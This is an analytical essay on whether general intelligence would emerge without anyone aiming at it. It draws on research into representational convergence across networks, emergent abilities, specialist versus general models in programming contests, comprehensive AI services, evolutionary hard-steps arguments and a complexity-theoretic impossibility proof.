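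The terms have changed since then. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. But on 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports this. So Brockman probably didn't put any of these payments at risk when he said in September that he thought AGI had arrived.

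The companies ended up relying on dates, which was sensible but doesn't show that "AGI" refers to nothing. Winter is real, and people know to prepare for it, even though an insurer that covers winter storms might write "1 December to 28 February" in the policy to avoid an argument about a cold day in March.

### Driving to the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares aiming for AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. His point is that a vague destination can still give a driver a direction. Someone leaving New York can know to drive west without knowing exactly where the Bay Area begins or which town she will stay in. San Francisco and San Jose are about 50 miles apart, which makes little difference to her route until she has crossed most of the country. When she gets close, she needs a more specific destination to know which exit to take.

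The comparison works if the rival definitions of AGI are close together relative to how far AI still has to go. That was a reasonable description of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which more than doubled the score on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities and would count as progress on almost any definition. But Astra was far better than Sol at learning unfamiliar games and worse on the tasks from 44 occupations. We can therefore be confident that Astra was much closer than Sol to AGI by ARC Prize's definition, but not that it was closer by the definition in OpenAI's charter.

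## Do different learning systems converge on the same representations?

Test scores measure how well a system does a task, but not how it represents the world, so some researchers have looked inside trained networks. They found that networks with different training represent the same things in partly similar ways, and that better networks seem to be more alike. If all capable learners came to represent the world the same way, whatever their makers wanted, they might also arrive at general intelligence without anyone aiming for it.

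*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for convergence. A representation is the pattern of internal numbers that a trained network uses to encode an input. We can treat these numbers as a position in a space with many dimensions, where a network might put a photo of a spaniel close to one of a terrier and far from one of a bridge. Huh and colleagues propose that as networks grow and train on more tasks, these arrangements become more alike, even if one network learns only from pictures and another only from text. They argue that this happens because all the data come from the same world. The title refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this comparison, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks learn to represent the world that produced them.

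### Why networks might converge

A network that only has to tell day from night could encode photos by brightness or sky colour. If it also has to name animals and judge distances, fewer encodings will work. Huh and colleagues add that a bigger network is more likely to find the best encoding, if there is one, and that networks tend towards simple solutions, which limits how much their encodings can differ.

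They also prove that some networks would converge in an idealised world. These networks learn by judging which observations tend to occur close together in time. The best they can do is to make the similarity of two observations equal, apart from a constant, to

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

where P(a) is how often a occurs and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. Suppose gulls make up 10 per cent of the events at a harbour but 40 per cent of those that happen near the arrival of a fishing boat. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. If every event produces exactly one photo and one caption, the ratio is 4 whether a network counts photos or captions, so both networks arrive at the same similarities.

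Real photos and captions don't pair up one to one, since "a gull on a wall" fits thousands of photos. Huh and colleagues accept that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that in such cases two networks' representations can match only to the extent that their data contain the same information.

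### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured agreement between pictures and text using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model encoded the images and a language model encoded the captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest other images in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own in the language model. The image's score is the share of these neighbours that match, so four matching image-caption pairs give a score of 0.4. The overall score is the average across all the images.

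Two identical arrangements would score 1, and two unrelated ones would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher when compared with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models whose representations were more similar to a vision model's tended to do better at common-sense reasoning and school mathematics.

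The choice of measure affected these results. Huh and colleagues first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs and not only the nearest ones, and found a very weak trend. They argued that it may not matter whether two networks agree about exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but a score based only on the nearest inputs can't show whether two networks' representations have the same overall structure.

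### Translating without a dictionary

Search engines often use text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network produces to represent the meaning of a passage. Two networks usually give the same passage different numbers. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a program called vec2vec to translate between two networks' embeddings without showing it the same passage embedded by both.

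Translating between two models' embeddings is like matching two maps of a country that have no place names and different orientations. The pattern of towns may be distinctive enough to match each town on one map to the same town on the other. The program learns to produce translations that are hard to tell apart from real embeddings, to recover the original after translating there and back, and to keep similar passages close together.

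The translator trained on each network's embeddings of a million passages, with no passages shared between the networks. In a test with 8,192 new passages, the translated embedding was closer to the correct embedding than to any other between 82 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Without translation, embeddings from networks adapted from different base models matched about as often as expected by chance.

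Because three of the networks were adapted from the same base model, BERT, their embeddings already matched at least 99 per cent of the time without translation. For networks with different base models, translation worked much less well on medical records, with between 1 and 60 per cent correct. When one of the two networks was CLIP, which had trained on images as well as text, the share correct ranged from almost zero to 72 per cent.

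The high scores are still good evidence that text networks share more than a few broad categories, since vec2vec used only the shape of the data. But Jha and colleagues limit their claim to networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective, so their result gives little support to the idea that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text converge on the same representations.

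### Agreement by chance

Agreement scores can rise with the size of the networks even if their representations have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found two reasons for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Larger networks use more numbers to encode each input, which raises the score that some measures give by chance. They also have more layers, each with its own representation, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers allow 144 comparisons and two with 40 layers allow 1,600, so the highest score will usually be higher for the larger pair by chance alone.

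To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the choice of the highest score. If s is the real score and τ is the score that shuffled captions exceed only about 5 per cent of the time, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.5 looks impressive, but if τ is 0.4, the corrected score is only 0.17.

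The correction lowered the correlation between CKA score and language model performance from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose steadily with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Better networks therefore seem to be more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, because it is about relations between things.

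### Agreement in a larger collection

With only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If a collection contains just two cars, they will probably be nearest neighbours in both a vision model and a language model. In a collection of millions, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make.

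*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared vision models with language models on up to 15 million images and captions. As the collection grew, their agreement on each item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still thousands of times higher than chance, because chance agreement falls too, but identical representations would agree fully at any size. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

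Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1 per cent of the total. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours, enough to cover a broad category such as vehicles. The original study used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, also about 1 per cent, so it had measured agreement about broad categories. So had Gröger and colleagues, who used the same number of images. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to between 100 and 250 words, so a lack of detail in the text can't explain the whole gap.

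Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models agree more with vision models, using the original Wikipedia images. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models didn't follow the predicted trend, and their agreement with vision models levelled off. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) say they think poor captions partly explain this. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with vision models and general knowledge was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. It rose to 0.66 with careful descriptions that people had written for the purpose, and was still 0.59 after the researchers cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. But they also used 1,024 images at a time, so their results support the trend only for broad categories.

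Vision and language models agree about broad categories more than chance would predict, and better language models probably agree more. But there is little evidence that they are converging on the same detailed arrangement. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the remaining mismatch comes from the data and that bigger networks therefore won't remove it.

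### Natural abstractions

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) had already conjectured more broadly that most of the abstract concepts people use are natural, and that many kinds of mind would learn roughly the same concepts.

A litre of water in a kettle contains about 3 × 10^25 molecules, but only the water's volume and temperature make much difference to someone across the kitchen. Wentworth thinks most of the world is like this. If he is right, a robot from another planet would also need concepts like volume and temperature to make tea. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", a program that could find the natural concepts in any environment, so that researchers could test the conjecture.

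*Natural Latents* (2025) proves a version of the idea for two agents that make the same predictions but may use different concepts. Suppose both watch a bent coin land a thousand times, and one thinks in terms of the coin's bias. She can estimate the bias from either half of the tosses, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about one half from the other. If the second agent's concepts also explain everything that the two halves have in common, they must contain enough information to work out the bias. The theorems still hold approximately when these conditions are only approximately true.

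This shows that some concepts are hard to avoid, but not how many human concepts are like the coin's bias. As evidence that real minds converge, *Natural Latents* cites how well people understand one another, engineers' success in grafting part of one network onto another, and the study by Huh and colleagues. The natural abstraction hypothesis and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis thus rest partly on the same experiments, and we can't count them as two independent findings.

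One reader commenting on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* pointed out that a concept can be useful without being the only useful one. A botanist classifies a tomato as a fruit and a cook treats it as a vegetable, and each would do worse with the other's concept. The reader thought competing schools in science were evidence against there being only one natural way to describe anything.

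### From shared representations to general intelligence

Even complete convergence would not establish Platonism about intelligence. Two accurate maps of London agree because they depict the same city, but their agreement doesn't show that the mapmakers share a single ability, or that either could plan a bus route.

Networks can also encode a problem in similar ways but differ in what they do with it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that their representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Herbst and colleagues found that agreement with vision was related to how well language models answered science questions, but not significantly to how well they did school mathematics. A network may need to know what dogs and bridges are like to answer a science question, and photographs are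 more likely to teach it that than algebra.

Huh and colleagues argue that networks trained on many tasks will become alike. They accept that a program that predicts protein shapes might have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. Their hypothesis therefore predicts that general systems will resemble one another, but not that a narrow system will become general.

The hypothesis gives some support to the view that training on text produces broad competence. If text and pictures lead to similar representations, a language model has already learned part of what it needs to interpret images. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer, one of the simplest connections possible, and the combined system could describe pictures and answer questions about them fairly well. This would help explain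 how developers added vision to language models. But showing that one skill can make another easier to learn falls far short of showing that all skills develop together.

### Other causes of agreement

Networks might also form similar representations because people trained them on the same things, just as shared training text, as we saw, can make benchmark scores rise together. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that nobody can obtain completely independent training data for today's largest models. It correctly argues that pictures and text overlap very little as data. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and they tend to photograph and write about the same things, so two networks could form similar representations because both learned what people find interesting. For example, there are far more pictures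 and descriptions of weddings than of the undersides of tables.

Networks with the same design may be alike before they learn anything. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the average CKA similarity score was 0.864 for networks with random parameters and 0.612 for trained ones, so training made them less alike. Network size can inflate CKA scores, so the exact figures may not mean much, but without untrained networks for comparison, researchers could easily credit learning for similarity that comes from a shared design. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the type of network predicted CKA similarity better than who had trained it or on what data. That study compared only four models, and counting shared neighbours didn't show the same division between types.

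Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and prefer designs that run well on the chips they have. Networks could therefore converge on something human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### A test without human data

Models of molecules and materials are a fairer test, because their data aren't about everyday human life. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared 59 of these models. Some took in the positions of atoms, and others took in strings of letters that stand for molecules or proteins. Their representations were significantly alike, and became more alike as the models improved. It is hard to explain this similarity by people's choices about what to photograph. But people still shaped the data, because chemists chose which molecules to include and invented the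 strings of letters, and much of the data comes from calculations that use human theories of physics.

A better test might use two drones that fly the same random routes through a forest, one with a camera and the other with a bat-like sonar. Nobody would choose what the drones recorded or write captions for it. Researchers would train two networks of different designs, one on the pictures and one on the echoes, without using any model already trained on human data, and compare how the two networks encode the same places. To rule out the problems in earlier studies, they would need to repeat the comparison with shuffled pairs and with untrained networks, and check whether the agreement holds when there are millions of places to choose from.

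If the networks' representations matched in detail, and matched more closely as each network got better at predicting its own recordings, the best explanation would be that the networks had all learned from the same forest. People would still have chosen the sensors and the place, so researchers would want to repeat the test with other sensors in other places. If the results held, they would be good evidence that the world leads different learners towards the same representations without human data.

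To connect this with general intelligence, the researchers would have to give the networks tasks they hadn't trained for, such as finding a way out of a cave or predicting where a falling branch will land. If the networks whose representations agreed most learned these tasks faster than others that predicted their own recordings equally well, that would suggest that the shared representation was helping. If they learned no faster, the two drones would still represent the forest in the same way, but we would know no more about whether either could use that representation to do anything new.

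## Would general intelligence arise if nobody aimed at it?

Someone who says that general intelligence will "emerge anyway" may mean that it will be a by-product of training for something else, or that competition between companies will produce it. We separated these two claims at the start. The speaker could also mean that nobody could prevent it.

Commuters cause traffic jams without aiming to, by driving to work at the same time. Competition between market traders lowers prices, though the traders don't aim at that. Neither result is inevitable in the way the sunrise is, since a town can close a road or fix the price of bread.

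### Abilities that nobody trained for

GPT-3 learned to translate and do arithmetic as by-products of its training, since OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent if smaller models lack them and larger ones have them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models typically do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then do much better. Its examples include multi-step reasoning and specialised programming tasks.

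The word "emergent" can suggest both that nobody trained the model for an ability and that the ability appeared suddenly, but either can be true without the other. A girl who reads a lot of novels may gradually learn to spell without any spelling lessons. A boy who practises riding a bicycle every day may find one morning that he can do it. The girl is the better comparison for whether general intelligence would arise without anyone aiming at it, because nobody set out to teach her to spell.

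But even she got some practice at spelling, because novels are full of correctly spelled words. OpenAI wasn't aiming at translation, but its training rewarded translation because some web pages give the same sentence in two languages. Text is unusual training material because people write about almost everything they do. A network that learned only to predict tomorrow's temperature would get no such practice, and we have no reason to expect it to learn French. So a large network can become broadly competent only if its training task involves many subjects.

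Current models are weaker evidence than GPT-3, because developers now deliberately train them in mathematics, programming and much else. But models still learn methods that nobody taught them. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the o3 model often wrote two programs for a difficult problem, a fast one and a slow but simple one, and compared their answers to catch mistakes. Nobody designed this strategy for the model, which learned it during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Checking a fast method against a slower, simpler one is also useful in accounting, so a method that a model learns for one task might help with others.

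### Whether the abilities appear suddenly

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden jumps might be a mirage caused by how researchers score answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. Its chance of getting the whole number right is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole number right |
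|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that steadily gets more digits right will score almost zero when only fully correct answers count, until it gets about 80 per cent of the digits right. Its score will then rise steeply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether we should still call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly on one score and gradually on another.

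Which score is right depends on what it is used for. One wrong digit in a bank account number sends the money to the wrong account, so a customer would care only about complete answers. A developer who wants to know how soon the next model will be reliable should count correct digits.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes later work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear when a model's prediction error falls below a certain threshold. The threshold remained when they scored the answers more finely. They therefore define an emergent ability as one that only models with lower error have. This would partly fill the gap in Gwern's argument between better prediction and broader competence. But if each ability has its own threshold, researchers can't tell from the prediction error alone which abilities will come next.

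Lu and colleagues doubt that the abilities are really new. They attribute them to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If they are right, larger models aren't gaining a separate new faculty for each task. That is compatible with the by-product view, because in-context learning lets a model attempt a task it has only just seen, which is close to what general intelligence requires. Stronger evidence against the view would be that in-context learning works only on tasks like those in the training text.

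Even if abilities improve smoothly, they can surprise developers. To predict an ability, someone has to think of it and measure it in smaller models. A company that never tests whether its models can pick locks won't know that they are getting better at it.

### Specialists and generalists in the same contest

If broad training produces strong abilities as a by-product, a general model might beat one built for a specific task. OpenAI compared the two on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils with a maximum score of 600. It built the specialist, o1-ioi, by giving its general model o1 extra training in programming. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi generated 10,000 solutions and used a procedure that people had designed for the contest to choose which ones to submit. It scored 213, near the middle of the human contestants.

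OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3 without the specially designed procedure. It generated about 1,000 solutions to each problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

But o3 was a newer model with much more training, so comparing it with the specialist wasn't fair. OpenAI's results on Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, include a closer comparison. o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training in programming raised it to 1807, and the selection procedure raised it to 2214, so specialising clearly helped a model of the same generation. The more general o3 then reached 2724.

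Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, compared more models. They gave a small and a large version of Nvidia's Nemotron model extra training on contest problems. These are some of the average scores for a single attempt at the 2025 olympiad's problems:

| Model | Training for contests by Ficek and colleagues | Score |
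|---|---|---|
| Small Nemotron (30 billion parameters) | None | 21.7% |
| Small Nemotron | A lot | 48.5% |
| Large Nemotron (550 billion parameters) | None | 45.5% |
| Large Nemotron | A little | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | None | 66.0% |

The small specialist beat an unspecialised model with about 18 times as many parameters. But the large model needed much less specialist training to overtake it, and GLM-5.2, another developer's general model, did better than both specialists. The specialists had also learned from over a million solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another general model, so they weren't really an alternative to general models.

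For the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues retrained the large model on solutions from GLM-5.2 and ran it on the problems during the contest. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and used up to 760 GPUs at once. A developer who wants to win one contest should evidently specialise, but start with the best general model she can get.

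### Why specialists might still win

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argue that limited resources favour specialists. An animal adapted to several environments isn't ideally suited to any of them, so a rival adapted to only one may do better there. They think markets also favour specialists, because customers will abandon AI systems that are too expensive or inaccurate for the job. Their main example from AI is AlphaFold, a program that greatly improved predictions of protein shapes by concentrating on that one problem. They doubt that a single system could predict protein shapes and fold laundry as well as two specialists could.

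They also think their view is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson. They argue that as computation grows, developers will need to build in less knowledge about proteins, but a system that works only on proteins will still do better than one that divides its resources among many problems. This is a fair reading of Sutton, because he objected to building in human knowledge, not to choosing one problem.

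Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a system could still get the benefits of specialising by sending different tasks to different parts of itself. Some large models already do something like this. The large Nemotron, for example, uses only 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters at a time. Goldfeder and colleagues see such designs as a concession that specialisation works. But a system made of specialised parts can still be general as a whole, just as a hospital with separate departments for hearts and bones can treat most illnesses.

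Their argument is strongest for tasks important enough to justify building a dedicated system, as AlphaFold was built to predict protein shapes. It is weaker for tasks that come up only once or that nobody has thought of yet, because nobody can build a specialized system for those in advance. AlphaFold's success therefore doesn't show that people will have no use for general intelligence.

### What competition would favour

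A company with enough different customers might also build a general model to save money, without caring whether it was intelligent. Suppose it costs £1 million to build a specialist for each task, while a general model costs £30 million to build and another £100,000 to adapt to each task. Covering ten tasks would cost £10 million with specialists and £31 million with the general model, but covering fifty would cost £50 million with specialists and £35 million with the general model. The general model is cheaper for 34 or more tasks.

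These figures are invented, and the result depends on how much the tasks have in common. If adapting the general model cost as much as building a specialist, the general model would never save money. Competition therefore favours generality only if training a model on some tasks makes it cheaper to train on others.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thought that an industry could become general even if no single system did. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes that we think about how companies develop AI systems and what services those systems provide, instead of imagining advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. One service might translate, another might design bridges and a third might check the designs. If developing new services is itself a service, the collection could take on any task, including a new one, although each service did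 only a limited job.

Such a collection would have general intelligence by the definition we have been using, much as a city can build a cathedral that none of its residents could build alone. But it would be odd to look for one property inside it that explained its abilities. Drexler's proposal therefore makes it more plausible that general intelligence will arrive, but less plausible that Platonism about it is true.

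Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push people away from AI systems that only give advice and towards agents, which act on their own. One reason is that agents are faster. A program that recommends share trades to a person will lose to one that makes the trades itself, because prices move before the person has finished reading. The other reason is that choosing actions helps a system learn. A program that can pick its own experiments will learn more than one that has to wait for whatever data people give it.

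Gwern gives good reasons to expect agents, but an agent doesn't have to be general. A trading program can act without human approval and still handle only prices. Drexler can also accept agents with limited jobs, such as booking a flight within a budget and then stopping. Getting from agents to general intelligence requires customers who want to hand over open-ended jobs, such as "run my business" or "make me money". Some customers clearly would, but others might prefer a chain of limited services because they can check each step and know whom to blame when something goes wrong.

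Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), called Drexler's ideas important but doubted many of his conclusions. Events since then have partly supported both men. Language models turned out very different from anything Drexler had expected. One model can translate, write programs and explain a medical report, whereas in his account most of the generality came from the whole collection of services. But companies often sell these models as limited services and adapt them for particular jobs, as Ficek and colleagues did. Four years after his report, Drexler thought his general picture still fitted quite well.

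We also can't tell how general these products would have become if none of the companies had been aiming at AGI.

### What evolution produced

Human intelligence is the one known case of general intelligence arising without a designer. Natural selection favors traits that help organisms leave descendants, and our ability to do algebra or write contracts is a by-product of that. If a process with no goal could produce general intelligence, companies spending billions on learning systems may seem almost certain to produce it too.

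But evolution's success is weak evidence that intelligence was likely to evolve. Intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether that happens on every planet like Earth or on one in a trillion.

The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of our arrival to argue in 1983 that it was very unlikely. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, set out his reasoning. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years, and humans appeared roughly halfway through. Carter considered how long beings like us would typically take to evolve:

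- If it typically took much less time than the Sun lasts, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
- If it typically took about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be a strange coincidence, since the processes of evolution and of the Sun's ageing have nothing directly to do with each other.
- If it typically took far longer, nearly all planets like ours would run out of time first. On the few where intelligent beings did evolve, they would necessarily have done so before the end, and probably not near the beginning.

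Carter thought evolution had to get through one or two "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than the time available.

Suppose many people each have an hour to open a padlock by trying combinations at random, and a typical person would need a hundred hours. About one in a hundred will succeed, and their finishing times will be spread evenly over the hour. If they have to open three such padlocks in turn, only about one in six million will succeed, and those people will take 45 minutes on average. In general, if there are n hard steps, the average finishing time is

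n / (n + 1)

of the time available. That is a half for one step, two-thirds for two and four-fifths for four.

Later research suggested that Earth may become too hot for complex life, or have too little carbon dioxide for plants, within 1 to 1.9 billion years. In that case, humans appeared after 70 to 80 per cent of the available time had passed, which fits two to four hard steps better than one. But we can't infer from the timing how hard the steps were. Someone lucky enough to open three padlocks in 45 minutes could have done so whether each lock usually takes a hundred hours or a million.

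### Were the steps hard?

Mills and colleagues surveyed eight lists of possible hard steps. All eight included the origin of life and the evolution of *Homo sapiens*. Other popular choices were oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and multicellular animals. People usually pick steps that seem to have happened only once. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so few people consider them a hard step.

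Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. Earth's surface might at first have been unsuitable for humans and for several earlier stages of life, and it might have taken billions of years to become suitable. Animals need oxygen, for example, and the early atmosphere had almost none. Similarly, if an oven takes an hour to heat up, the bread will come out late even though baking it was never unlikely. On this view, Carter dismissed the first possibility too quickly, because evolution can be fast once conditions are right.

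An evolutionary step that appears to have happened only once may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out. Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not disproved it. They think beings like us were more likely to evolve than Carter believed, but don't claim that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* considers this alternative and still favours hard steps, partly because they would make intelligence extremely rare, which would explain why we see no sign of it elsewhere. But Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled to have found none, because they have searched so little of the sky. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* also mentions the possibility that complex life needs many slow but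 predictable steps. The timing alone can't easily distinguish these explanations.

Even if Carter was right, most of the hard steps wouldn't matter for AI, because engineers don't have to create life or wait for oxygen. Only the last step, from the intelligence of other animals to that of humans, resembles their problem, and engineers, unlike evolution, can train a machine on what humans have already written. So the hard-steps argument weakens the claim that AGI must be easy because humans evolved without anyone aiming at intelligence, but it doesn't show that AGI is unlikely.

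### Crows, apes and octopuses

Other clever animals are better evidence than humans are, because only an intelligent species could ask this question, however unlikely intelligence was to evolve. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs and use them to pull grubs out of holes. The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived more than 300 million years ago, and birds don't have the layered cortex that mammals use for much of their thinking. Evolution therefore seems to have produced flexible problem-solving separately in birds and mammals, whose brains are organised differently.

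Octopuses are even more distantly related to us. Our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably something like a worm. Yet an octopus can learn to open a jar to get the crab inside. More than half of its nerve cells are in its arms, so its intelligence, if that is the right word, doesn't depend on a brain much like ours.

Apes are weaker evidence of convergence. Chimpanzees use tools and plan ahead, but they probably inherited much of the brain needed for this from an ancestor they shared with us only six or seven million years ago. Humans and chimpanzees therefore don't count as two independent cases of intelligence evolving.

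These cases suggest that moderately flexible intelligence isn't a fluke, and the reports of a general factor in mice and pigeons fit this, if they hold up. But no crow or octopus has developed science, or a language in which it could explain a plan to a stranger. Most octopuses live alone and die within a few years, so they have little chance to teach one another. Moderately flexible intelligence may have evolved several times, but intelligence capable of science and that kind of language only once.

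The choice of examples may also be biased, because biologists notice animals that behave like people, such as crows that make hooks. Most animal lineages, including beetles, have flourished for hundreds of millions of years with small brains. A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest, so a large brain is worth having only if it helps the animal get more food or raise more young. If the comparison with companies holds, competition will produce general intelligence where solving varied and unfamiliar problems is profitable, and narrower skills everywhere else.

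### A proof that machines can't learn to be like us

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that general intelligence is practically impossible to reach by machine learning, even if someone aims at it. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a human. She has perfect data, with as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

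They also set her a very low standard. The program only has to choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would, and her method doesn't have to find such a program every time. They grant that a suitable program exists and fits in her computer's memory, but argue that finding it is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic computer could finish the search. For example, a task that takes n³ steps for a problem of size n needs a million steps when n is 100, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

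The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. We get a source of examples, each a string of 0s and 1s with a label of 0 or 1. We know that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and we have to determine which is true.

This sounds easy, but an earlier proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that it is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows:

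1. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. We could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. We could run it several times and test the resulting programs on new examples.
4. If the best program did noticeably better than chance, we would know that a perfect program existed. If not, we would know that there wasn't one.
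5. So we would have a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible.
6. Dr Ingenia therefore has no such method.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that current AI systems are "decoys", which seem human-like only until somebody tests them carefully. It says that building separate abilities and joining them wouldn't help, because any fast way of doing that would also be a fast way to solve the whole problem, which the paper argues is impossible.

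Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the second step goes wrong. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof assumes that the method will also work on any examples a computer could generate quickly, including ones that have nothing to do with people. Human behaviour has a lot of structure: chess players follow the rules of chess, for instance, and people rarely speak in random strings of letters. A method that relies on this structure might learn human behaviour and fail on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the contradiction would not follow.

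Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the objects in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that machines can't learn to recognise those objects, though they have been doing so since 2012. The proof would also rule out machines learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

Guerzhoy's objection seems right. Sudoku is a similar case. Computer scientists have proved, under the same sort of standard assumption, that no fast method can solve every Sudoku if grids can be any size. But people still solve the ones in newspapers, so to show that a particular puzzle is hard, we would have to look at that puzzle.

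Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes cases as hard as those in Perfect-vs-Chance. People can follow any set of instructions with pencil and paper, including those for a secret code, and no machine could learn to predict the coded messages without the key. But Guerzhoy points out that the machine's failure wouldn't be very interesting, since another person couldn't predict the messages either. The task might also become much easier if the data included the pencilled working. He thinks a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and allow for learning methods that happen to suit human behaviour.

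Language models also make it hard to believe that human behaviour is as difficult to learn as the proof assumes. Writing is a large part of what people do, and the scaling law implies that GPT-3 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 18 per cent. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, random guessing would give it far less than 1 per cent. A few pages of prose is a complex situation, the kind in which Van Rooij and colleagues say a method might fail even if it works in simple ones.

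A program could also be competent without being human-like. It could excel at law, medicine and unfamiliar games while making choices that no person would make. So even a sound proof about imitating people would leave open whether a machine could have another kind of general intelligence.

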